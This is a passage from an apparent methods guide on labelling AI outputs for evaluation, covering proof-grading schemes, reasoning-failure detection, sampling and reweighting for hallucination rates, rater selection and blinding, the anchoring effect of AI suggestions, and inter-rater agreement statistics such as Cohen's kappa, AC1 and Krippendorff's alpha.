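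Even a scheme this detailed leaves room for judgement. If a proof gets everything right except the fourth part, a rater who considers that part incomplete will give 6, and one who considers it flawed will give 5. Ma and colleagues also told their experts not to use the scheme as a rigid checklist and to give credit for valid alternatives. This is fairer to proofs that take a different route, but each rater must then decide how much of the expected argument an alternative step replaces.

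Before the main grading, the experts went through a calibration phase to align their judgements and agree on rules for edge cases. More than one expert scored 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. They resolved disagreements by discussion. This is good agreement for a difficult task, but a one-point margin is wide. Two people choosing randomly among the eight possible scores would be within one point 34% of the time. Chance agreement is even more likely when scores cluster near the bottom of the scale, and the average here ranged from 1.26 to 3.09 depending on the competition. A single point can also separate a complete proof from one with a gap. The other 59% of proofs have only one expert's score.

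The schemes can be wrong. The experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and high-quality, which leaves roughly 20 problems with a weaker scheme. Ma and colleagues also found that automated judges came closer to the experts' scores when they had the scheme. With o3 as the judge, the average error was 1.68 points without supporting material and 0.96 with the scheme and reference solutions. Some of this improvement may occur because the judge and the experts follow the same scheme. If the scheme does not cover a gap in a proof, both may miss it.

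### When the text doesn't settle the label

A model can reason badly without stating anything false, for example by repeating work it has already done or giving up on an approach that would have succeeded. Li and colleagues built ARBOR to find such failures in a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The tool tracks what the model has established and which approaches remain open, and flags steps that, for example, contradict an established result.

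Four natural language processing researchers read a sample of the steps ARBOR had flagged, along with the surrounding text, and judged whether each step showed the failure it was flagged for. Excluding two flags they couldn't decide on, they confirmed 110 of 176 (62.5%).

| Failure named by ARBOR | Flags confirmed |
|---|---|
| Drawing a conclusion that earlier results don't allow | 27 of 34 |
| Continuing to search after finding a correct solution | 33 of 43 |
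| Wrongly rejecting an approach or misjudging a check | 8 of 11 |
| Repeating earlier work | 28 of 44 |
| Abandoning an approach or goal that could still succeed | 14 of 44 |

Abandoned approaches had the lowest rate and were also the hardest to judge from the text. One of the tasks was the 24 Game, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. With 3, 3, 8 and 8, the solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). If a model tries 8 ÷ 3, gets an awkward fraction and moves on, a rater can see that it dropped that approach. But the rater has to work out that 8 ÷ 3 leads to the solution to know that the model gave up too early.

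The raters initially couldn't decide 11 cases of this kind, some of which came from a simpler detection method that Li and colleagues were comparing with ARBOR. The researchers then showed the raters ARBOR's own check of whether the approach could still succeed, along with the steps leading up to it. The raters settled nine cases, agreeing with the check in seven. The totals in the table include the ARBOR flags settled this way. These judgements weren't independent of the tool, but they barely changed its results, and the confirmed share of abandonment flags stayed at 32%.

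Only one person rated each case, so the study can't measure agreement between raters. ARBOR's definitions also didn't always match human judgment. In a follow-up, one rater reviewed 45 steps that restated earlier content, which ARBOR doesn't count as repetition. The rater counted 16 of the 25 restatements of the model's own results as repetition, but only 5 of the 20 restatements of information from the puzzle.

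### The written argument and the model's process

All these labels describe only the written argument. Yeadon and colleagues cite earlier research showing that this text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, a model could recall the answer to the square question from its training data and then write a derivation for it. If the derivation were flawless, a rater should label it sound, even though it played no part in producing the answer.

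A correct answer can also come with a faulty written argument. One physics question in Yeadon and colleagues' study asked whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a player fits a mute. It goes down because the mute adds mass. The model answered "down" but argued from the amplitude of the vibration, which doesn't support that answer. The researchers describe the model as having got lucky, but readers can't tell from the text whether it was guessing or had picked up the correct relationship without writing it down.

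Li and colleagues similarly warn that their labels are not "ground truth about why a model reasons as it does". Finding out why requires an experiment, such as changing a step in the written reasoning and having the model continue from there. If changing the step never changes the answer, the model probably didn't depend on that step. Researchers often call this dependence "faithfulness", but they also use that word for a different property, whether a source supports an answer. Raters should judge whether a step is true and follows from the earlier ones, not whether the model understood, guessed or remembered.

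## Choosing items, raters and working conditions

After defining a criterion, evaluators must choose which outputs to label, who will label them and what the raters can see while they work. Poor choices can spoil the labels even when the definition is clear and every rater follows it.

### Which items to label

In a random sample, every output has the same chance of selection, so the share of hallucinations in the sample estimates the share in the whole collection. But random sampling works badly for checking an automated judge when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a company has logged 10,000 answers from an AI assistant, and 850 of them (8.5%) contain a hallucination. A random sample of 300 answers will include about 26 with hallucinations, which is a small number for measuring how often the judge detects them.

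A stratified sample divides the collection into groups and draws a set number from each. *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (Sugiyama, Oyama and Kataoka, 2026) used one to evaluate AI image editors that had to solve printed worksheets by drawing on them. It took two outputs for every combination of 11 tasks, four kinds of instruction and five editors, or 440 in total. A random draw of that size would have left about 30 of the 220 combinations empty. Two outputs are too few to judge any one combination by, but larger groups can be informative. On the 40 outputs from the counting task, the automatic scorer matched the majority of human raters 87.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% overall.

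An enriched sample takes extra items from places where errors are likely. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built the TRIVIA+ dataset this way. They gave a large commercial model questions with a source passage and compared its answers with human reference answers using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. They kept only questions that scored below 0.1, expecting hallucinations to be more common there, and had two smaller models answer them. In the finished set, 35% of the 3,224 answers are unfaithful to the passage.

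The researchers chose the questions by looking for bad answers from only one of the three models, so the 35% isn't any system's error rate in ordinary use and can't be used to rank the models fairly. The filter may also miss subtle errors, such as an answer that repeats the reference almost word for word but changes a date. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and found that detectors separated hallucinations from sound answers about equally well at different levels of overlap. This suggests that the filter didn't greatly change how hard the hallucinations are to detect, but it doesn't show how the filter affected the rate.

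Reweighting can recover the real rate if evaluators know how they selected the items. Suppose 1,000 of the company's 10,000 answers have low overlap with the reference, and 400 of these contain a hallucination. The other 9,000 contain 450. The company labels 100 low-overlap answers and 200 of the others, and finds 40 and 10 hallucinations. The raw rate is 50 out of 300, or 16.7%, about twice the true rate. But each low-overlap item represents 10 answers in the collection, and each of the others represents 45:

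estimated rate = (40 × 10 + 10 × 45) / 10,000 = 8.5%

The margin of error is about 2.9 percentage points, slightly smaller than the 3.2 points for a random sample of 300, and the company has 50 hallucinations to test its judge on instead of 26. The benefit is smaller than it looks because more than half of all the hallucinations (450 of 850) are in the high-overlap group, and only 10 labelled items represent them. If the judge tends to miss these hallucinations, the sample will give only a rough idea of how often.

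TRIVIA+ can't be reweighted in this way to represent all the original questions, because it excluded those on which the large model scored 0.1 or more. Evaluators who want both an error rate and a good supply of errors should take at least some items from every group and record how many items each group contains.

### Natural and inserted errors

Researchers can also get enough errors by creating them. They can change a date by hand or tell a model to write a wrong answer, as HaluEval did with GPT-3.5. This provides labels without any human reading, but a label may be wrong because the model may fail to produce an error when asked, and the supposedly sound answers may contain unintended hallucinations.

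Inserted errors can also be unrealistically easy to detect. Chen and colleagues tested a small model trained on labelled examples from each dataset, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an automated judge without that training. F1 in the table is a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations. The specificities are calculated from Chen and colleagues' other figures.

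| Dataset | Errors | Method | F1 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Inserted | Trained detector | 0.996 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| HaluEval | Inserted | Automated judge | 0.825 | 87.2% | 75.8% |
| RAGTruth | Natural | Trained detector | 0.671 | 70.0% | 91.3% |
| RAGTruth | Natural | Automated judge | 0.617 | 85.6% | 79.5% |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | Trained detector | 0.663 | 77.2% | 70.3% |
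| TRIVIA+ | Natural | Automated judge | 0.694 | 82.1% | 71.1% |

The trained detector was nearly perfect on inserted errors and much worse on natural ones. It had probably learned to recognise how deliberately false answers are written, since Chen and colleagues found that a language model's internal representations clearly separated these answers from sound ones.

The judge, by contrast, had about the same sensitivity on RAGTruth as on HaluEval, and slightly higher specificity. Its F1 was much lower on RAGTruth, but F1 falls when hallucinations are rarer, and they made up only about 18% of the RAGTruth answers in the test, compared with half of the HaluEval answers. Inserted errors therefore seem most misleading when a detector can train on them. They are still useful for testing whether raters or judges notice a particular kind of mistake, but estimating how well a detector will work in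 practice requires natural errors.

### Who should label them

Evaluators can save money by matching the rater to the item, but they need to know what each kind of rater is likely to miss. Anyone who can search the web can find out that Paris wasn't founded in 1887, but it takes medical knowledge to notice that an answer about chest pain leaves out an urgent warning.

Crowd workers, who take short paid tasks on online platforms, are quick to recruit in large numbers and best suited to judgements that need little training. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 US crowd workers labelled texts that other people had already coded for research papers. The crowd workers consistently agreed with the original coders less than language models did. Agreement with those coders isn't the same as being right, but the result suggests that a judge checked against crowd labels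 may be more accurate than the labels themselves.

Trained raters can learn a detailed definition and apply it to long material, but evaluators have to pay to train them and check their work. Chen and colleagues trained 18 fluent English speakers in two rounds, auditing their labels and giving feedback. Afterwards, individual raters were right only about 77% of the time, which the researchers attribute to the length of the passages. When two raters agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

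The researchers responded by collecting more labels. In the first stage, two raters labelled each answer sentence by sentence. If they disagreed, two more joined, and then another two if there was still no clear majority. The researchers then removed several weak raters, using a statistical model that estimates each person's error rate from the pattern of agreement, and had three people label each remaining item. Adding raters only after a disagreement saves money, but it misses errors that the first two raters share.

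Domain experts can catch errors that take professional knowledge to notice. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI and human work on tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average. They needed at least four years of experience and a strong résumé, and they had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Additional experts from the relevant occupations served as raters and compared pieces of work without being told who or what had produced them. These raters agreed 71% of the time.

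Physicians also disagree often. HealthBench tests AI answers to health questions against written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of its physicians and found that they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would have agreed about 65% of the time.

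Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly have reduced disagreement. Differences in general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, but this test was weak because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had labelled.

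How often experts agree seems to depend heavily on what they are asked. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, domain raters agreed 99.8% of the time. They checked specific facts, such as whether a calculated value fell within a stated tolerance, while the *GDPval* experts ranked whole pieces of work and often considered style and layout. Breaking a broad judgement into small factual checks should therefore raise agreement and may allow cheaper raters to do some of the checking, but it can also leave out the qualities that made expert judgement necessary.

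Expert time is expensive. *MedFabric* (2026), a study of fabricated medical claims, paid three raters with biomedical training $50 an hour. *GDPval* needed 1,980 comparisons per model (220 tasks, three outputs per task and three experts per output), and each comparison took more than an hour on average. At *MedFabric*'s rate, these comparisons would cost at least $99,000 per model if the experts made each one separately.

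There are cheaper options between the general crowd and the professions. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) used the recruitment platform Prolific to hire 21 domain experts and 156 fact-checkers to settle disputed labels of medical hallucinations. Prolific had reviewed the experts' professional certifications, and the fact-checkers had passed tests of finding inaccuracies and supplying valid references. For many hallucination labels, skill at checking sources is probably more useful than a degree in a related subject.

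### Working conditions

Raters are less likely to skim when they have enough time for each item. TRIVIA+ passages average 9,300 characters, or roughly 1,500 words, which take about six minutes to read, not counting any checking. The longest is ten times that length. A fixed fee per item gives raters a reason to read less, so evaluators should time a pilot and base the pay on how long the work takes. Limiting how much each rater does also helps prevent fatigue. *Beyond Majority Vote* allowed each person at most four tasks per batch.

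Access to sources protects against raters judging a claim by how plausible it sounds, and prevents them from disagreeing only because they fill gaps differently. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a health question lacked context or was ambiguously worded as when it contained no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Raters should therefore see the full conversation and any documents the model used, and be able to search for anything else they need to apply the criterion.

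Hiding the model's name helps keep its reputation from influencing raters. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each work with one of six language models after reading a description of it. A third of them were given a description of a more capable model than the one they used, and another third were given a description of a less capable one. Before using the model, the "oversold" group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average and the "undersold" group at 4.79. The gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close. The quality of people's work depended on the real model, not on the description.

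These participants gave a general impression of a model, which expectations can influence more easily than they can influence a check of a founding date. The effect on hallucination labels may therefore be smaller, but hiding the model's name takes almost no effort, so there's little reason to risk showing it.

A model's style is harder to hide than its name. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from files but noticed that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Editing out these features would change the work raters judge. Evaluators can instead check how well the blinding worked by asking raters afterwards to guess which model wrote each item.

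Raters shouldn't see automatic scores either, because a score can influence their judgement and make the scoring program look more accurate than it is. They also shouldn't see each other's labels, because agreement between raters means little if they can copy. Sugiyama and colleagues hid all of this from their three raters, along with the instructions given to the image editors. But one rater was an author of the study and so knew what the team hoped to find, despite the blinding.

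The order of items can also affect the labels. If raters label all of one model's answers in the morning and another's in the afternoon, tiredness could look like a difference between models. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for evaluating AI in businesses, therefore shows people from the relevant line of work human and AI output in random order, with the source hidden.

### When raters see AI suggestions

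Evaluators often try to save time by having a model label the items first and asking people to correct its mistakes. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. The main dataset contained 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Raters could give each quote any number of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism".

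Five people labelled each quote in each version of the task. One version had no suggestions. The other three showed GPT-4's labels as a list of suggested tags, as a list described as coming from AI, or as choices already highlighted on the screen. A label counted as the group's decision if at least three of the five chose it.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the group also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
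| GPT-4's F1 with the group's labels as the reference | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The F1 of 0.79 comes from the version with a plain list of tags; the other ranges cover all three versions. GPT-4's labels were the same in every comparison. Its measured performance rose because the human labels had become more similar to them. Llama 3.1 70B's F1 similarly rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when its own suggestions had influenced the reference labels.

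The suggestions also changed what the results appeared to show. The group applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four quotes without them and to 19 with the list of tags. An analyst could have concluded that data was a common reason for getting vaccinated, even though the unaided raters had hardly found it.

The usual quality checks would not have exposed the problem. People who saw suggestions failed the built-in test questions about as often as those who didn't, and they reported more confidence in their answers. Agreement also rose, with the share of GPT-4's labels chosen by all five raters going from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did little to reduce their influence.

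Raters who saw suggestions also took longer, though some of the added time may have come from an extra question they had to answer about how helpful the suggestions were.

The labels in this study depended on interpretation, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been improvements. Crowd workers may also be easier to influence than experts, and a rater looking for a false date has something definite to check. But even if the suggestions improved the labels, evaluators couldn't use those labels as independent evidence of GPT-4's accuracy. Suggestions from a different model wouldn't necessarily solve this problem, because the two models' labels resembled each other more than either resembled the unaided human labels.

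It is safer for raters to save their own label before they see any suggestion. If they then change it, evaluators can keep both versions and look at what caused the change. Unaided raters can still make the same mistakes as a model, but not because they saw its suggestion.

### When raters use AI without saying so

Raters can also consult a language model on their own. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowd workers, 44 had seen signs of AI use. That figure counts researchers, not workers who use AI, and researchers worried about the problem may have been more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

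The rate seems to depend heavily on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowd-work service. Its detection rules flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small and a flag isn't proof, but the gap is too large to be chance. Both groups had approval ratings above 98% for earlier work, so a good rating offers little protection.

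The most common warning signs in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey were an AI-like writing style and very fast completion, each reported by 28 of the 44 researchers. Only completion time helps when raters just click "hallucination" or "no hallucination". Asking raters for a short reason and a link to the evidence gives evaluators more to examine, though a model can write those too.

Researchers have tried several counter-measures:

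- Among the surveyed researchers who had seen AI use and taken precautions, 68% had warned workers about it and 61% had included attention checks. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that a warning may also give people the idea.
- About a third had disabled copying and pasting, and 19% had added puzzles meant to stop automated programs.
- *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) banned AI use, blocked known browser agents, which are AI programs that can operate a web page, and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of an item.
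- Morabito and colleagues put a button on each task page that people couldn't see but an automated program could press. After this and other checks, they replaced ten participants.

None of these measures stops a rater from reading an item aloud to a chatbot on a phone. When independence matters most, a small supervised group is safer than a large anonymous one. But a complete ban on AI isn't always necessary. Many of the surveyed researchers accepted some AI help, including for factual tasks. A rater who uses a chatbot to find a web page and then reads the page has still checked the claim. If the rater just copies the chatbot's verdict, though, the label is automated, and evaluators who don't know this will treat it as an independent check.

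### A labelling plan for 300 items

The company with 10,000 logged answers could use the following plan to estimate its assistant's hallucination rate and check an automated judge. The plan is for short factual questions with reference answers, and it uses the factual-correctness guideline given earlier. The times are estimates that the company should replace with its own after a pilot.

The company uses the sample from the reweighting example, which has 100 answers chosen at random from the 1,000 with low overlap and 200 from the other 9,000. It shuffles the answers and hides the overlap scores, the model's name and the judge's labels.

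| Work | Who does it | Items | Minutes per item | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and pilot | Three trained raters, three hours each | 20 practice items | – | 9 |
| First label | One of the three raters | 300 | 6 | 30 |
| Second label | A different one of the three | 240 | 6 | 24 |
| Specialist label | A clinician | 30 medical items | 10 | 5 |
| Settling disagreements | A fourth trained person | About 24 | 12 | 5 |
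| Total | | | | 73 |

The 240 items labelled twice are all 200 high-overlap answers and 40 random low-overlap ones. Each high-overlap answer represents 45 answers, so a wrong label on one shifts the estimated hallucination rate by 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for a low-overlap answer. Including some low-overlap answers lets the company measure agreement in both groups.

The plan assumes that raters will disagree on about a tenth of the double-labelled items, close to the rate at which Valjakka and colleagues' two raters disagreed. It also assumes that 30 items will be medical. The company should pick these out by subject before labelling starts, because a rater without medical training may not realise that an answer needs a clinician. The clinician labels these items without seeing the other labels, and the clinician's label becomes the reference label.

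Each trained rater assigns 180 labels in nine two-hour sessions of 20 labels each, which the company can spread over two weeks to limit fatigue. The raters work in a supervised room or on a monitored call. At $50 an hour for everyone, the labelling would cost $3,650.

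## Measuring how far raters agree

The company's labelling plan gives 240 of its answers a second label. Comparing the two labels on each answer shows how reliable the labelling is, and the simplest comparison is raw agreement:

raw agreement = items with matching labels / items that both raters labelled

Chance alone can make this figure high. Two people who each flag a random 5% of the answers will agree on 90.5% of them. Most other agreement statistics therefore compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

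agreement beyond chance = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for agreement below chance. Expected agreement is the difficult part to calculate because nobody observes chance agreement directly, as Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement*. It comes from a model of how raters would label if they weren't responding to the items, and different models give different results.

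### The effect of prevalence

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, is for two raters. It assumes that raters labelling by chance would each use every label as often as they really did, but on random items. Expected agreement is then the first rater's share of a label times the second rater's share, added up over the labels:

expected agreement (kappa) = sum of (first rater's share × second rater's share)

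The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2001 as an alternative. It averages the raters' shares into a single share, p, for each label. With K labels:

expected agreement (AC1) = sum of p(1 − p) / (K − 1)

For yes-or-no labels this is 2p(1 − p), which can never exceed 0.5.

The table shows both statistics for two imaginary sets of 200 answers. The raters disagree on 40 answers in each set, but hallucinations are common in the balanced set and uncommon in the rare set.

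| | Balanced set | Rare set |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters: hallucination | 80 | 4 |
| Both raters: no hallucination | 80 | 156 |
| Only the first rater: hallucination | 20 | 20 |
| Only the second rater: hallucination | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

In the balanced set, each rater flags half the answers, so chance agreement is 50% under both kappa and AC1. Both coefficients are 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

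In the rare set, each rater flags 24 answers, or 12%. Expected agreement for kappa is 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.789, so kappa is 0.011 / 0.211 = 0.05. Expected agreement for AC1 is 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.211, so AC1 is 0.589 / 0.789 = 0.75.

All three figures for the rare set are correct, but they measure different things. Raw agreement shows that a second rater would repeat four labels out of five. Kappa shows that the raters hardly ever flag the same answers. They have four flagged answers in common, and two people flagging 24 answers each at random would have about three. AC1 is high because the raters agree on most of the sound answers, and its formula counts little of that agreement as chance.

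The contrast between the two sets is easier to see if evaluators calculate agreement separately for each label. They double the number of items that both raters gave the label, then divide by that doubled number plus the number of disagreements. In the rare set, agreement is 8 / 48, or 17%, for hallucinations and 312 / 352, or 89%, for sound answers. In the balanced set, it is 80% for both.

### The dispute over AC1

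Supporters of AC1 argue that kappa can make good labelling look worthless. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters gave the same score to 13 of 14 models on one attribute, but kappa was 0.00. Kappa is always zero when one rater gives every item the same label, however often the other rater agrees. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which studies social media posts about AI harms, reports the same problem.

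Kappa also falls as the property becomes rarer, even when the raters are just as careful. Menzner and Leidner consider raters who each mislabel 10% of items at random. Two such raters agree on 82% of items at any prevalence, but their kappa is 0.64 when half the items have the property, 0.53 at a prevalence of 20% and 0.25 at 5%. Over the same prevalences, AC1 rises slightly, from 0.64 to 0.71 and then 0.76. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes Gwet's own objection to kappa, which is that it calculates chance agreement from all the labels, as if raters had assigned every one at random.

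Defenders of kappa reply that its fall reflects a real problem. At 5% prevalence, raters with a 10% error rate are as careful as before, but only about a third of their flags are right. The statistician Helena Kraemer and colleagues pointed out in 2002 that high reliability is generally very hard to achieve when the subjects are nearly all alike.

The stronger objection to AC1 is that it can score well above zero when raters label at random. As one label becomes rarer, such raters agree more often, but AC1's estimate of chance agreement falls. When Menzner and Leidner simulated raters who ignored the items and gave a positive label 20% of the time, AC1 averaged 0.53, while a version of kappa for several raters stayed close to zero. They cite a 2023 paper by Vach and Gerke that also concludes that AC1 uses a different model from kappa and isn't a repaired version of it.

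For reference labels, kappa is usually the better main statistic, because evaluators need to know whether raters can pick out the hallucinations. Reporting only an AC1 of 0.75 would hide that the raters in the rare set can't do this consistently. But a low kappa doesn't always mean that the raters are poor. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had an automated judge assess 300 responses, each in six languages. The judge's labels for whether the model had refused to answer matched across languages 99.89% of the time, yet a chance-corrected statistic was 0.00. A single odd label among the 1,800 would produce exactly these figures. With so little variation, no statistic can show whether the judge recognises refusals, so the sample needs more of them.

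Adding options that nobody uses can also make agreement look better. Menzner and Leidner give an example in which three raters labelled four news sentences using a list of 31 bias types. Raw agreement over all the yes-or-no decisions was 91% and AC1 was 0.90, mostly because the raters agreed on which types were absent. Leaving out the 20 types that nobody had chosen lowered these figures to 76% and 0.65, while the kappa-type statistic stayed at 0.23. Four sentences are too few to judge the raters, but unused options can inflate agreement in the same way whenever evaluators use a long list of hallucination types.

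### Other numbers of raters and other scales

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, matches agreement statistics to different kinds of data. The main choices for reference labels are:

| Labels | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered labels | Cohen's kappa |
| Two raters, ordered scale | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more raters, same number of labels for every item | Fleiss' kappa |
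| Missing labels or uneven numbers of raters, any scale | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Two or more raters, one label very common | AC1 beside one of the above; AC2 for an ordered scale |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With the common quadratic weights, the credit for a pair of scores is:

credit = 1 − (difference between the scores / range of the scale)²

Weighted kappa replaces observed and expected agreement in the kappa formula with the average credit raters receive and the average they would receive by chance. With quadratic weights on a 0-to-7 scale for proofs, two raters who give 5 and 6 receive a credit of 0.98, and two who give 0 and 7 receive none. This is sensible if a one-point difference is trivial. If one point separates a complete proof from one with a gap, quadratic weights are too generous. Linear weights are a little stricter and would give 5 and 6 a credit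 of 0.86.

Correlation cannot substitute for a measure of agreement. If one rater always gives two points fewer than another, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. This is an example of rater severity.

Fleiss' kappa compares every pair of labels on an item. If n raters label an item and n_c of them choose label c:

agreement on the item = sum of n_c(n_c − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

When two of three raters choose "hallucination", only one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 1/3. This is the lowest possible score with three raters and two labels, because at least two raters must agree. Observed agreement is the average item score, and expected agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all ratings.

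Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average distance between labels on the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between labels drawn from the whole pool. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. For scores, it can be the squared difference. An item with two of its three labels still counts, but an item with only one drops out because there is no other label to compare it with. For two raters and unordered labels, alpha is nearly the same as kappa when both raters use each label at similar rates. In the rare set, alpha is 0.055 and kappa is 0.053.

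Alpha can handle items with different numbers of labels, but adding raters after a disagreement still lowers it, because the disputed items then have the most labels. Chen and colleagues added raters this way in the first stage of TRIVIA+. Using only the first two labels on each item avoids the problem.

### Text spans

Spans need a different approach, because raters leave most of a text unmarked and would agree on nearly every character. The usual solution is to treat one rater's spans as predictions and the other's as the reference, then calculate F1, which ignores text that neither rater marked. Suppose one rater marks "1887" in "Paris, founded in 1887" and another marks "founded in 1887". The spans are 4 and 15 characters long and share 4 characters:

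character-level F1 = 2 × 4 / (4 + 15) = 0.42

Another measure, intersection over union, divides the number of characters both raters marked by the number either rater marked, giving 4 / 15 = 0.27. If evaluators count only exact matches, F1 is 0 even though both raters found the same error, so evaluators should state which version of F1 they use. James also describes gamma, which pairs the raters' spans, measures differences in both position and label, and corrects for chance.

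*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports a character-level F1 of 0.88 and an intersection over union of 0.83 for the second dataset in *Halluscoring 2026*. These figures, and the dataset's kappas of 0.80 to 0.92, measure agreement between an expert and research assistants who reviewed the expert's completed records. Two people who each labelled unmarked answers would probably agree less.

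### Why a higher kappa doesn't mean better labels

HalluScore, the first dataset in *Halluscoring 2026*, has kappas from 0.94 to 0.977, while TRIVIA+ has a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46. The higher kappas don't necessarily mean that HalluScore has better labels, because the figures come from very different work.

| | HalluScore | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Cohen's kappa for two raters, separately for each of 17 models | Fleiss' kappa on cases with three labels |
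| Decision | Whether an answer is a hallucination | Which of four labels fits each sentence |
| Evidence | A verified answer with supporting evidence | A source passage averaging 9,300 characters |
| Questions | Screened for ambiguity; most chosen because they trigger hallucinations | Chosen because a large model's answer shared few words with the reference |

The evidence given to raters probably affects their agreement most. One HalluScore question asks when the Syrian poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and a model answered "1945". The *Halluscoring 2026* raters had a reference answer saying he graduated from the University of Damascus, so both could see that the model had accepted a false premise. Without it, one of them might have checked only the year and missed the error.

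TRIVIA+ raters had to find the evidence themselves and decide what it implied. In an example from their instructions, an answer calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar, but the article mentions only his surname. The correct label is "not mentioned", but a rater who knows Docter's job or reads quickly could easily choose "supported".

The selection of questions widens the gap. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) excludes matters of opinion and questions that can be interpreted in more than one way. This is reasonable for a factual test, but it also removes many of the cases on which raters would disagree. Chen and colleagues instead looked for answers likely to contain hallucinations, and they describe the resulting material as ambiguous.

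The TRIVIA+ figure of 0.46 also describes individual raters, while the dataset's final labels combine several votes. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate the reliability of an average, gives 3 × 0.46 / (1 + 2 × 0.46) = 0.72 for three raters. This is only a rough guide to majority labels, and it assumes that raters make mistakes independently.

None of this shows that the TRIVIA+ labels are as accurate as the HalluScore ones. To find out, evaluators would need to have the same well-equipped experts check a random sample from each dataset.

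### How many items to label twice

An agreement statistic from a sample needs a confidence interval. The 95% interval for kappa is 0.49 to 0.71 in the balanced set and −0.10 to 0.21 in the rare set. The rare-set interval includes zero, so those data are compatible with no agreement beyond chance.

For yes-or-no labels from two raters who flag about the same share of items, p, a large-sample formula gives the approximate variance of kappa, k, on N items:

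variance = (1 − k) / N × [(1 − k)(1 − 2k) + k(2 − k) / (2p(1 − p))]

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. The table shows how many items evaluators need to label twice to get a margin of ±0.10 if kappa is 0.60.

| Share of items that raters flag | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 250 |
| 20% | About 390 |
| 10% | About 700 |
| 5% | About 1,350 |

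The number of items can be a misleading guide to how precisely kappa is estimated, as the company's sample shows. If kappa is 0.60 in both groups, the margin is about 0.26 for the 200 high-overlap answers, 5% of which contain hallucinations, and about 0.25 for the 40 low-overlap answers, 40% of which do. The smaller group is just as informative about kappa because a larger share of its answers contain hallucinations. Neither margin is narrow, and the formula is rough for samples with so few hallucinations.

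Published sample sizes depend on the study's purpose. A medical imaging study, *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, used 59 cases because a published table gave that number for testing kappa against 0.50. That may be enough to show that kappa is above 0.50, but not to measure it precisely. With evenly balanced labels, a kappa of 0.80 on 59 items has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.65 to 0.95.

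For other statistics and more complicated samples, evaluators can use a bootstrap. They draw items at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new sample of the same size. They recalculate the statistic on the new sample, repeat both steps perhaps a thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the sample has several answers to each question, they should draw questions and include all the answers to each one, because answers to the same question tend to be difficult in the same way.

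### Agreement before and after discussion

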